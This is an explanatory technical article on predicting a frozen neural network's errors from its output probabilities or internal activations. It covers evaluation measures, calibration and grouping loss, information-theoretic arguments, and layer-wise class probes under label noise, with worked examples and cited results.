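# Predicting a neural network's errors from its internal activations

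## What an error predictor is and what it may look at

An error predictor is a model that estimates whether another model's output is wrong. The other model, called the base model, is a trained neural network whose weights stay frozen. The error predictor, or meta-model, is usually smaller and learns from a record of the base model's successes and failures. Researchers have built error predictors for image classifiers and, more recently, for language models and the agents that run on them. Some meta-models receive only the base model's output, while others also receive the numbers it computes while producing that output. The main question in most of this research is how much those internal numbers improve the predictions, and the measured gains range from substantial to almost nothing.

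A classifier sorts photographs into ten classes, including deer, horses and dogs, and labels a new photograph "deer". Nobody has checked the label, and a meta-model must decide whether the system accepts it or passes the photograph to a person. *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (Chen, Navrátil and colleagues, 2019) gives more serious examples, such as a doubtful diagnosis that should go to a doctor, or a self-driving car that should slow down when its obstacle detector has low confidence.

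The classifier processes the photograph in layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its hidden state, or activation. The final layer produces one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the logits for deer, horse and dog are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and ignore the other seven classes. The exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1.1, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The base model's answer is "deer", and its confidence, the probability it gives to that answer, is 0.66.

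A network's confidence is already a rough error predictor, and the network outputs it with every answer, so a meta-model has to improve on it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that wrong answers tend to come with lower confidence than right ones, across images, text and speech. But confidence is misleading if read as the probability of being right. Their classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 86% on the digits it got wrong, and 91% on random noise. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared many scores on image classifiers, including some from networks trained specifically to spot errors. None did better than plain softmax confidence across the full range of conditions.

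### The error label

The meta-model learns to predict an error label:

e(x) = 1 if the predicted class differs from the true class, and 0 otherwise.

A blurred photograph may leave the true class in doubt, so the ideal score for an input x is a probability of error. In *DOCTOR*, a method for detecting misclassifications, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) write this probability as Pe(x) = 1 − P(Y = f(x) | x), where f(x) is the predicted class and Y the true one. They prove that the best possible rule rejects an answer whenever Pe(x) exceeds a cutoff. Nobody knows the true probability P, so Pe(x) has to be estimated. One minus the confidence is an estimate that uses the base model's own probabilities in place of P, while a meta-model learns its estimate from the base model's actual errors.

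To train an error predictor for a language model, researchers must first define what counts as an error. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used two cybersecurity tasks with different definitions. For multiple-choice questions, the label was 1 if the chosen option differed from the reference answer. In the open-ended task, the model had to name the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness. The label was 1 if the response contained an identifier that does not exist in the catalogue, so a real but irrelevant identifier counted as correct. A meta-model trained on these open-ended labels therefore predicts fabricated identifiers rather than errors in general.

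### Levels of access

Chen and colleagues write the base model as a chain of functions, F(x) = f_n(…f_2(f_1(x))…). The output of the first layer is x_1, the output of the second is x_2, and so on up to x_n, which is the final probability vector ŷ (written y_hat in plain text). A black-box meta-model computes its score from that vector alone:

z = G(ŷ)

A white-box meta-model receives the output of every layer:

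z = G(x_1, x_2, …, x_n)

The score z is high when the answer is probably right. Any number that ranks right answers above wrong ones will do, even if it isn't a probability. The simplest black-box score is the network's confidence, which is the largest entry of ŷ.

Because x_n is the same as ŷ, the white-box meta-model receives everything the black-box one does, plus the lower layers. A fair test of the internals therefore compares two meta-models fitted in the same way, one with the lower layers and one without. Comparing the white-box meta-model with raw confidence mixes two gains, one from the internals and one from learning on recorded errors. Chen and colleagues saw both gains when they trained on noisy labels.

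Between the bare answer and the full internals lie intermediate levels. In the table, each row adds to the row above it.

| Access | What the meta-model can use | For the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The final answer | The word "deer" |
| Input and answer | The input as well | The picture |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each possible answer | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 |
| Internals | Hidden states and gradients (how the output or the training loss would shift with a small change to a weight or input) | The lists of numbers from every layer |

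A meta-model can also work from the input alone. In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) train a second image network on photographs labeled by whether the base model got them right. Without running the base model, this network can then predict whether it would get a new photograph wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021) describes a similar method that uses an ensemble of decision trees. Such a meta-model can learn which inputs the base model tends to get wrong, but it has no information about what happened inside the base model on a particular input.

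The row on probabilities is more complicated for language models. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each from a new softmax over the whole vocabulary, so a long answer has no single confidence. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) notes that averaging over tokens can hide the one uncertain token, while a sum of token scores tends to track the length of the answer. A user can also ask a language model the same question several times and use the agreement between answers as further evidence. Li and colleagues use the term "output-side information" for everything available without internals: the prompt, the answer, its probabilities and the repeated samples.

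The terms "black-box" and "white-box" don't reliably indicate what a predictor may look at, because papers use them differently. Chen and colleagues classify output probabilities as black-box. Granese and colleagues call them "totally black box" and reserve "partially black box" for a setting that allows gradients. Li and colleagues call them gray-box, as does *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), because commercial services often expose token probabilities, while hidden states usually require running a copy of the model on one's own machines. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) classifies the same probabilities as white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which concerns outside testing of AI systems, classifies limited access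 to hidden states as grey-box. A claim that a white-box method beats "black-box baselines" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether those baselines had access to output probabilities.

### How the meta-model learns

The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows the usual protocol. They divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, into 30,000 for the base model, 10,000 for the meta-model and 10,000 for tuning. They set aside the 10,000 test images until the end. They trained the base model on its share, froze it, ran it on the meta-model's share and recorded each answer as right or wrong. At roughly 90% accuracy, this gives the meta-model about a thousand errors to learn from.

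Fitting the meta-model is then an ordinary two-class classification problem. If the meta-model gives an error probability p, the usual training loss for one example is −[e log p + (1 − e) log(1 − p)], which is small when p is close to the label e. The meta-model can be a simple one, such as logistic regression or gradient boosting. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of its inputs and maps it to the range from 0 to 1. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees and can capture combinations of inputs that a weighted sum misses.

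The base model's training images are a poor source of errors because the model has already fitted most of them. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), by Corbière, Thome and colleagues, reports that on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes, the network got 95.56% of its training images right but only 65.96% of its validation images.

Holding out data leaves less for training the base model, however. The base model of Chen and colleagues reached 90.4% accuracy on the test images, compared with a reported 92.5% for the same design trained on the full training set. A small held-out set may also contain very few errors if the base model is good. When Corbière and colleagues trained their meta-model on a held-out tenth of the data instead of the training set, a score for finding errors (the area under the precision-recall curve) fell from 0.57 to 0.33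 for one digit classifier. The score barely changed on CIFAR-100, where errors were plentiful. Training a meta-model requires plenty of errors typical of new inputs, and holding out data is the most common way to get them, though not the only one.

For a fair test, related examples must stay on the same side of the split, so Li and colleagues grouped all responses to one prompt together in their open-ended task. Every method must also use the same frozen base model, so that all meta-models are tested on the same errors. Jaeger and colleagues describe how a method that alters the classifier can score better by making the classifier worse, since the new errors may be easy to detect.

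### Measuring how well it finds errors

Accuracy is a poor measure here. If the base model is wrong 2% of the time, a meta-model that always predicts "right" is 98% accurate but never finds an error. Most researchers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct outputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging an output varies. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct output. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

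For example, suppose a meta-model scores two errors 0.9 and 0.3, and three correct outputs 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. This gives six pairs of one error and one correct output. The error at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct outputs, and the error at 0.3 scores higher than only the one at 0.1. Four of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair. If a score is high for correct answers, as z is, we reverse its sign before computing the AUROC.

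Suppose another meta-model scores the errors 0.7 and 0.6 and the correct outputs 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Each error outranks two of the three correct outputs, so the AUROC is again 0.67. But a person who has time to check only the highest-scoring output finds an error with the first meta-model and a correct output with this one.

The two meta-models differ in AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that are flagged. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each error. The first meta-model ranks the errors first and fourth, which gives (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. The other ranks them second and third, which gives (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. Chance level is roughly the error rate, here 0.4.

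Researchers use the AUPRC when errors are rare, because even a low false-alarm rate can then mean many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are errors, and a threshold catches 80 of them while flagging 5% of the correct outputs. That looks good on the receiver operating characteristic curve, but 5% of 9,900 is 495, so only 80 of the 575 flagged outputs, or 14%, are errors. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues for precision-recall plots for this reason. With Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, confidence reached an AUROC of 0.97 but an AUPRC of only 0.48. This is still far above the chance level of 0.017, and an AUPRC is hard to interpret without its chance level. On CIFAR-100 they measured a higher AUPRC, 0.62, with a lower AUROC, 0.87, largely because a fifth of the answers there were wrong.

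*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that rarity alone does not make the AUPRC the better measure. It proves that correcting a misordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises the AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair sits, but raises the AUPRC more if the pair is near the top. A reviewer who can check only the most suspicious outputs therefore has reason to prefer the AUPRC. For comparing meta-models with no particular use in view, the AUROC is more neutral, and it makes results easier to compare across base models with different error rates.

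Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration is a separate property: it means that a score of 0.2 corresponds to a 20% chance of error. Jaeger and colleagues show that a meta-model can rank errors well without being calibrated, and vice versa. If the base model errs 10% of the time, a meta-model that outputs 0.1 for every input is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Another meta-model might give every input a score between 0.90 and 0.91, with every error scored above every correct answer. Its AUROC is 1, but its scores are far above the actual error rate of 10%.

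Ranking the photographs by how likely the network is to be wrong is enough to decide which ones go to a person. The threshold can be chosen on held-out data so that, say, a fifth of the cases go to review, or so that at most 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. Someone who has to weigh the harm of a mistake against the effort of a review, case by case, also needs calibrated probabilities. A threshold is only reliable if new inputs resemble the ones used to choose it. Jaeger and colleagues set a threshold to cap the error rate among accepted answers. The error rate stayed within the cap on ordinary test images but began to exceed it as they corrupted the images more heavily.

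## How a hidden layer can hold information about errors that the output probabilities lack

A classifier computes its probabilities from its last hidden state, and it computes that hidden state from the photograph:

input x → hidden state h → logits z → probabilities ŷ → confidence

Each arrow is a fixed calculation. Two different photographs may look the same after a calculation, but two identical ones can never come out different. Information about the error can therefore disappear along the way, and none can appear. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. Let I(e; h) be the mutual information between the error label e and the hidden state h, which is how much knowing h reduces the uncertainty about e on average. Then

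I(e; ŷ) ≤ I(e; h) ≤ I(e; x)

For a language model that picks its words at random from its probabilities, x has to include the answer as well as the prompt, because the prompt alone doesn't determine the answer. And h has to include the states at every token position in a layer, because attention moves information between tokens and can give one token's state information that it lacked a layer earlier.

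The inequality allows the hidden state to help but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the probabilities were exactly the true ones given the photograph, one minus the confidence would equal Pe(x), the ideal error score, and a meta-model also given h could do no better than output the same number. The classifier would still make mistakes, on blurred photographs for instance, but its hidden state would hold no further information about which answers were wrong.

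So hidden states can help predict errors only if the output probabilities are flawed. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) strengthens this to an equivalence for meta-models that estimate the base model's loss on each input. A meta-model that uses only the base model's probabilities can beat the loss estimate they imply only where they are miscalibrated. One that also uses the input or a hidden representation can beat that estimate even when the probabilities are calibrated overall, if they are wrong for some group of inputs that those features identify.

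### Equal confidence, unequal accuracy

Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of 200 photographs, 100 taken in daylight and 100 at dusk. It gets 95 of the daylight photographs right but only 65 of the dusk ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But the confidence can't separate the errors from the correct answers because it is the same for every photograph, so its AUROC for predicting errors is 0.5.

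If a hidden state separates daylight from dusk, a meta-model that reads it can score the dusk photographs as riskier. Pairing each of the 40 errors with each of the 160 correct answers gives 6,400 pairs. In 35 × 95 = 3,325 of them, the error is at dusk and the correct answer is in daylight, so the error correctly gets the higher risk score. In 5 × 65 = 325, the reverse is true and the order is wrong. In the other 2,750 pairs, both photographs were taken in the same light, so their scores tie and each pair counts half. The AUROC is (3,325 + 1,375) / 6,400, or about 0.73.

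Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, measure this kind of flaw, which they call grouping loss. Let S be the confidence, C the average accuracy of all inputs with that confidence, and Q the true chance that the answer to one particular input is right. With a = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, the expected squared error of the confidence splits into three parts:

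E[(S − a)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[(Q − a)²]

The terms on the right are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. If every daylight photograph has Q = 0.95 and every dusk photograph has Q = 0.65, the calibration loss is zero, the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the irreducible loss is 0.1375, for a total of 0.16.

Recalibrating the confidence doesn't remove grouping loss. A rule that changes every 0.8 to 0.75 still gives the daylight and dusk photographs the same value. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the loss stays the same under any invertible remapping and under perfect recalibration. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) add in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a remapping that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which answers are accepted. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant,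 can reorder inputs slightly. In their tests on CIFAR-100, it improved calibration but left the distance from the ideal ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most. They say that small predictors trained on hidden representations can also reorder inputs, but they did not include one in that comparison.

Nobody knows Q for a real photograph, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the grouping loss. They sorted inputs into 15 bands of confidence. Within each band, they used the values in the network's penultimate layer and a record of which answers were right to fit a decision tree that split the inputs into regions. Each tree was in effect a small white-box meta-model. They then measured the accuracy in each region on inputs not used to fit the tree, and corrected for chance differences and for the width of the bands.

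The table shows results for ConvNeXt Large, an image classifier trained on the thousand-class ImageNet dataset, and for BART, a language model that judged whether a question belonged to a named topic.

| Base model and test data | Accuracy | Grouping loss (lower bound) | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, ordinary ImageNet photographs | 84.1% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large, photographs with heavy artificial snow | 43.8% | 0.030 | 0.031 |
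| ConvNeXt Large, paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions | 34.8% | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| BART, topics seen in training | 88.2% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.015 | 0.015 |

A loss of 0.055 means that the true accuracy typically differs by at least 0.23 (the square root of 0.055) from the average at the same confidence, compared with 0.15 in the daylight example. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, none of the 27 networks had an estimate above 0.003, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.05. The room for improvement therefore seems small on familiar inputs and much larger on unfamiliar ones, though not for every network. AlexNet, an old and weak classifier, had an estimate of only 0.003 on the renditions. Some of the loss arises because the networks did better than average on sketches and worse on embroidery and tattoos.

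These estimates may be too low, because a tree with a limited number of regions misses finer differences. But they overstate what the hidden layer adds to the full output, because they compare it with confidence alone. For example, if a network is overconfident about horses and underconfident about dogs, this adds to the grouping loss, but a black-box meta-model could correct it using the predicted class.

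### What softmax and the output matrix discard

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. The deer photograph had logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. A photograph with logits of 12.0, 11.0 and 10.1 would get the same probabilities, 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The energy score, −log Σ exp(z), depends on the level, so it is −2.4 for the deer photograph and −12.4 for the other. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) reports a real pair of images with nearly equal confidence but different energies. An image like those in training had a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while an image from an unrelated collection of house numbers had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

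Before softmax, the network multiplies its last hidden state h by an output matrix W to get the logits, z = Wh (plus a constant). Suppose h has three numbers, the logit for deer is h₁ + h₂, and the logit for horse is h₃. The states (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) both give logits of 4 and 2. They differ along the direction (1, −1, 0), which is in the null space of W, the set of directions that W maps to zero. If the classifier fails more often on inputs with the state (3, 1, 2) than on inputs with (1, 3, 2), a meta-model can learn this from h but not from the logits.

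In real classifiers the null space can be large. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on its output. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) found that hidden states vary strongly along directions with little or no effect on the output. They suggest that training barely shapes these directions, because it acts only through the output, and that the directions therefore keep general information about the image. They used these directions to detect images unlike the training data, and the directions helped most when the images were very different. *ViM* (2022) also reports that simple scores computed from the features detected images of textures better than the best score based on probabilities.

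However, detecting unfamiliar images is different from detecting errors. A classifier may correctly label an unusual drawing of a dog and mislabel an ordinary photograph of one. These results show that the discarded directions hold information about the input, but only suggest that this information helps predict errors.

In language models, by contrast, the output matrix maps few numbers to many. GPT-2's turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so it need not discard anything. Yet *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that about a dozen directions in the hidden state have almost no effect on the logits, and that certain neurons write almost exclusively to them. This makes the hidden state longer, which can still flatten the probabilities because the model rescales the state before applying the output matrix. Some of this hidden content therefore already affects the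 model's confidence. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) describes another use of such weak directions. The hidden state of the token that starts every text lies almost entirely in them, so other tokens can direct attention they don't need to it without disturbing the output. This use has no obvious connection with errors.

*HARP* (2025) tests these directions on false answers from language models. It splits the hidden state into the part that produces the logits and the remainder, and uses only the remainder to detect false answers. Detection was much worse with the whole hidden state or with randomly chosen directions. This result is closer to showing that the hidden state holds information the output probabilities lack, but the paper compares ways of reading the hidden state and doesn't measure whether they improve on the probabilities.

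A hidden state can contain the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In a task from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model picked a value from about 50 candidates and was right about a quarter of the time. On the trials it got wrong, a linear classifier recovered the right value from the last layer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. A meta-model could flag an answer that disagrees with such a classifier. But the right value may also have had the second-highest probability on many of those trials, in which case the output probabilities were informative too.

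### Why hidden states can be more useful than the raw input

The data-processing inequality implies that the input holds at least as much information about the error as any hidden layer. A meta-model with unlimited computing power and data could therefore work out the chance of error from the input alone and would not need the internal activations.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a language model's hidden states cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, though they may contain just as much. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that for almost every setting of the weights, a standard language model gives any two different prompts different last-token states. They found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models. Their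 algorithm reconstructs the prompt from a layer's hidden states, but it needs the state at every position. The last state alone also determines the prompt, but they leave finding an efficient way to recover it to future work, so a hidden state can contain information that is hard to extract.

The same problem affects grouping loss. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that the loss is zero if the classifier gives every input its own output. Two photographs rarely get probabilities that match to the last digit, so strictly there may be no groups. However, no practical meta-model could learn to identify photographs from those digits.

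Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes this difficulty into account. First choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Let H_V(e | h) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach when it predicts e from h, and let H_V(e) be the lowest it can reach without h. The usable information is the difference:

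I_V(h → e) = H_V(e) − H_V(e | h)

If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains, in the ordinary sense, the same information as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing until someone decrypts it.

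Suppose an input consists of two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the base model errs exactly when they are equal. Logistic regression on a and b can do no better than predict a 0.5 probability of error every time, so the usable information is zero. If a hidden layer computes the product ab, logistic regression on ab can predict every error. The usable information rises to one bit, the maximum when errors occur half the time, even though the product adds no information to a and b.

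A larger meta-model could compute the product itself, but it needs data to learn how. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how far usable information measured on a sample can be from its true value. The limit typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and it is looser for more flexible families of models. The meta-model of Chen and colleagues had about a thousand errors to learn from. A network that starts from raw pixels would have to use those few errors to learn both how to recognise animals and which ones confuse the classifier. The classifier's hidden layers have already learned much of this from 30,000 labeled images. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines a measure of information that accounts for limited training data, and processing can increase information under that measure too.

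To find what hidden states add to the output, *Conditional probing* (2021) gives both predictors the same baseline B:

I_V(h → e | B) = H_V(e | B) − H_V(e | B, h)

If B contains the full prompt and answer, the hidden state adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it can still add usable information. Li and colleagues measure the same kind of difference with AUROC and call it the conditional gain. It was small on one of their two tasks and clearer on the other.

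A small gain can also mean that there was little left to find. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places a probe's score between a floor, which simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, the best score the full input allows. In an experiment with small networks that combined the results of simulated studies, a change in the data cut a probe's R² (the share of variance it explained) from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe still recovered about 80% of the range between floor and ceiling. Garg did not test error prediction, but the same calculation applies to the 200 photographs. Confidence explains none of the variance in the errors there, and the difference between daylight and dusk explains 0.0225 / 0.16, or 14%. If nothing else in the photographs predicts the errors, a probe with an R² of only 0.10 has recovered 71% of the explainable variance.

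## Class probes at every layer

A class probe is a linear classifier that takes one layer's hidden state and predicts the correct class. With a probe on every layer, a meta-model can compare the class that each layer supports with the network's final answer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced these probes to study how representations change with depth. For the hidden state h_k of layer k, the probe computes

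ŷ_k = softmax(W_k h_k + b_k)

where W_k has one row of weights per class and b_k has one constant per class. Training adjusts only W_k and b_k, so the network's own answers stay the same. Alain and Bengio compare the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

One study put probes on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the validation images. The error fell to 94% after the first residual unit (a few layers with a shortcut around them), 76% after the seventh and 31% after the sixteenth and last, so the deeper layers held more usable information about the class.

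### From probe outputs to an error score

Chen and colleagues used the same probes to predict errors, in four steps:

1. They trained a ResNet on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images and froze it.
2. On another 10,000 images, they fitted a class probe to the output of every layer, up to and including the final probability vector. They treated each residual unit as one layer and numbered the layers up to 17.
3. They joined the outputs of all the probes into one list per image and recorded whether the network's own answer was right.
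4. They fitted logistic regression or gradient boosting to predict that record from the list.

With ten classes and 17 layers, the probes produce about 170 numbers per image. This is far fewer than the hidden states contain, which helps because the meta-model has few errors to learn from. For the photograph labeled "deer" with a confidence of 0.66, these numbers might show that the probe on layer 12 gave "horse" a probability of 0.60 and that "deer" became the most probable class only at layer 15. A black-box meta-model would not have this information because it receives only the ten final probabilities.

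One weakness of this design is that the probes and the meta-model learn from the same 10,000 images. A probe is usually more accurate on the images used to fit it than on new ones, so the meta-model learns from more accurate probe outputs than it will receive at test time. *LogitDynamics* (Beigelman and Freiman, 2026), a later method of the same kind, avoided this by fitting the probes and the error predictor on separate images.

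### Results with clean and noisy labels

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment under three conditions. In the first, all labels were correct. In the second, they gave 30% of the base model's training images a wrong label, chosen at random from the other nine classes, which lowered the model's test accuracy from 90.4% to 77.4%. In the third, they also corrupted 30% of the labels used to train and tune the meta-model. The test labels were correct in every condition. The table gives the AUROC for predicting errors on the CIFAR-10 test images.

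| Error score | Clean labels | Noisy base model only | Noisy base model and meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Final output, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Final output, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All probes, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All probes, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

With clean labels, the lower layers added nothing. The boosted white-box and black-box models tied with each other and with plain confidence. Logistic regression on the probes did worse than confidence, and Chen and colleagues could not find a satisfactory reason. The shared training images may partly explain the result, but the researchers did not test this.

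With noisy labels everywhere, the AUROC was 0.74 for confidence, 0.80 for a boosted model on the final output, and 0.88 for a boosted model on all the probes. So training on recorded errors added 0.06, and the probes added another 0.08. Temperature scaling of the confidence made essentially no difference in any condition.

It may seem odd that corrupting the meta-model's own labels cost it only 0.01. If the base model is right about an image, there is a 30% chance that the recorded label is wrong and the answer counts as an error. If the base model is wrong, there is a 3% chance (30% divided by nine) that the corrupted label happens to match its answer. For an image with a true chance of error p, the chance of a recorded error is therefore

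0.97p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.30 + 0.67p

At 77.4% accuracy, about half of the recorded errors are actually correct answers. But 0.30 + 0.67p increases with p, so a meta-model that learns to predict the recorded errors ranks the images in the right order. This depends on the noise being random. If annotators mislabeled mostly blurred photographs, the meta-model would also learn which images annotators tend to mislabel.

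### Why lower layers matter more under label noise

Gradient boosting gives a rough measure of how much each input contributes to the predictions. With clean labels, the most important inputs came from layer 17, the last layer, and were mainly the scores of the predicted class and the class with the next-highest score. With noisy labels, the meta-model made almost no use of layer 17 and relied on layers 12 to 16, especially 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer 17 is directly exposed to the wrong labels, while the layers below it keep more robust features.

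These importance scores can mislead, because neighbouring layers have similar outputs and boosting may pick only one of two equally useful inputs. Layer 17 still carries information about errors under noise, since a meta-model given only the final output reached 0.80, but judging by the scores, it adds little once the layers below it are available.

Experiments on networks that memorise wrong labels support the explanation. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that probes on such networks can be informative. Alain and Bengio had avoided these networks because they expected probes on them to be meaningless. Ketha and Ramaswamy's probe describes the training images of each class by a subspace of the hidden layer, then assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's hidden state. They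 fitted the probe on the same corrupted labels as the network. One network for handwritten digits was trained with about 72% of the labels wrong. It classified 34% of the test images correctly, and the probe on its later layers classified over 80% correctly.

The effect depends on how many labels are wrong. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the probe on the best layer was slightly less accurate than the network when 18% of the labels were wrong, and 20% more accurate in relative terms when 36% were wrong. Chen and colleagues used a noise level between these, 30%. Ketha and Ramaswamy also trained without the usual safeguards against memorisation, which probably makes the effect larger than in ordinary training.

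In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tracked the accuracy of both the network and its probes during training. The network's test accuracy rose, peaked and then fell as it fitted the wrong labels, while probe accuracy at the best layers usually fell less. When they replaced the network's output weights with weights from a linear probe on its last hidden layer, many networks became more accurate without further training. Part of the problem was therefore in the output weights, which did not make full use of how well the last hidden layer separated the classes. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) reports a related pattern in a ResNet with four blocks. Memorising wrong labels made the last block's features less useful for another task but did not harm the earlier blocks,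 except when 80% of the labels were random.

A meta-model can therefore compare the network's output with a probe at a lower layer, before memorised labels distort the prediction. If the probe at layer 16 favours "deer" and the network outputs "horse", the output may reflect memorised labels. But if the probe is more accurate than the network, the operator could use the probe's answer instead. Some of the white-box gain under label noise may therefore come from the base model being easy to improve.

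### Unfamiliar images

Chen and colleagues also mixed CIFAR-100 test images into the CIFAR-10 ones. The two datasets share no classes, so every prediction on a CIFAR-100 image is an error. With clean labels, the boosted white-box and black-box models tied again, and both matched plain confidence at 0.89. With noise in both training sets, the white-box model scored 0.84, the black-box model 0.77, and confidence 0.72.

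Another comparison from the noisy condition used thresholds that accept 70% of the correct answers. On CIFAR-10 alone, 95% of the answers the white-box model accepted were right, compared with 87% for confidence. With the CIFAR-100 images mixed in, these shares fell to 71% and 54%. Given the base model's accuracy, this means the white-box model accepted roughly a fifth of the CIFAR-100 images and confidence accepted nearly two fifths.

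The paper concludes that white-box meta-models do better "in noisy settings and/or out-of-domain scenarios". Its table supports the claim about noise but not a separate advantage on unfamiliar images, because that advantage disappeared when the labels were clean.

*Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (Shen, Bu and colleagues, 2022) later retested the white-box method on networks trained on clean labels, with more mixed results. The method predicted errors worse than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.902 against 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and 0.803 against 0.868 on CIFAR-100. But it was better at separating most kinds of unfamiliar images from familiar ones. For the CIFAR-10 network, it detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.969, against 0.863 for confidence. The gain was smaller for Tiny ImageNet images, which look more like CIFAR-10 (0.889 against 0.873).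 This advantage may depend on how unfamiliar the images are, and CIFAR-100 images closely resemble CIFAR-10 ones.

Shen and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement depends on the lower layers. Retraining only the network's output layer raised the AUROC for house numbers to 0.929. A meta-model using several layers and the same ordinary training loss reached 0.933. Using several layers made a large difference only with Shen and colleagues' own training objective, under which the meta-model outputs a distribution over possible probability vectors. With that objective, the AUROC was almost 1.00 using several layers and 0.906 using only the last. A second round of training can therefore account for much of a gain that seems to come from the internal activations.

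### When an earlier layer is right and the last one is wrong

An earlier layer can help correct an error only if it supports a better answer. In *Vertical Fusion*, Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and uses attention to combine them. They froze the transformer and, for each of 16 image collections, trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers. On CIFAR-100, the last layer's classifier got 948 of the 10,000 test images wrong, and at least one earlier classifier was right on 420 of these, or 44%. Across the collections, this share ranged from 18% on ImageNet to 76% on two ten-class collections.

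The rates overstate what a meta-model could use. One collection, of tissue images, has only two classes, so any layer that disagrees with a wrong answer is automatically right. The first layer alone "recovered" 43% of the last layer's errors there. Eleven attempts at a ten-class problem will also produce some correct answers by chance. Chance successes are much less likely on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and had the lowest rate.

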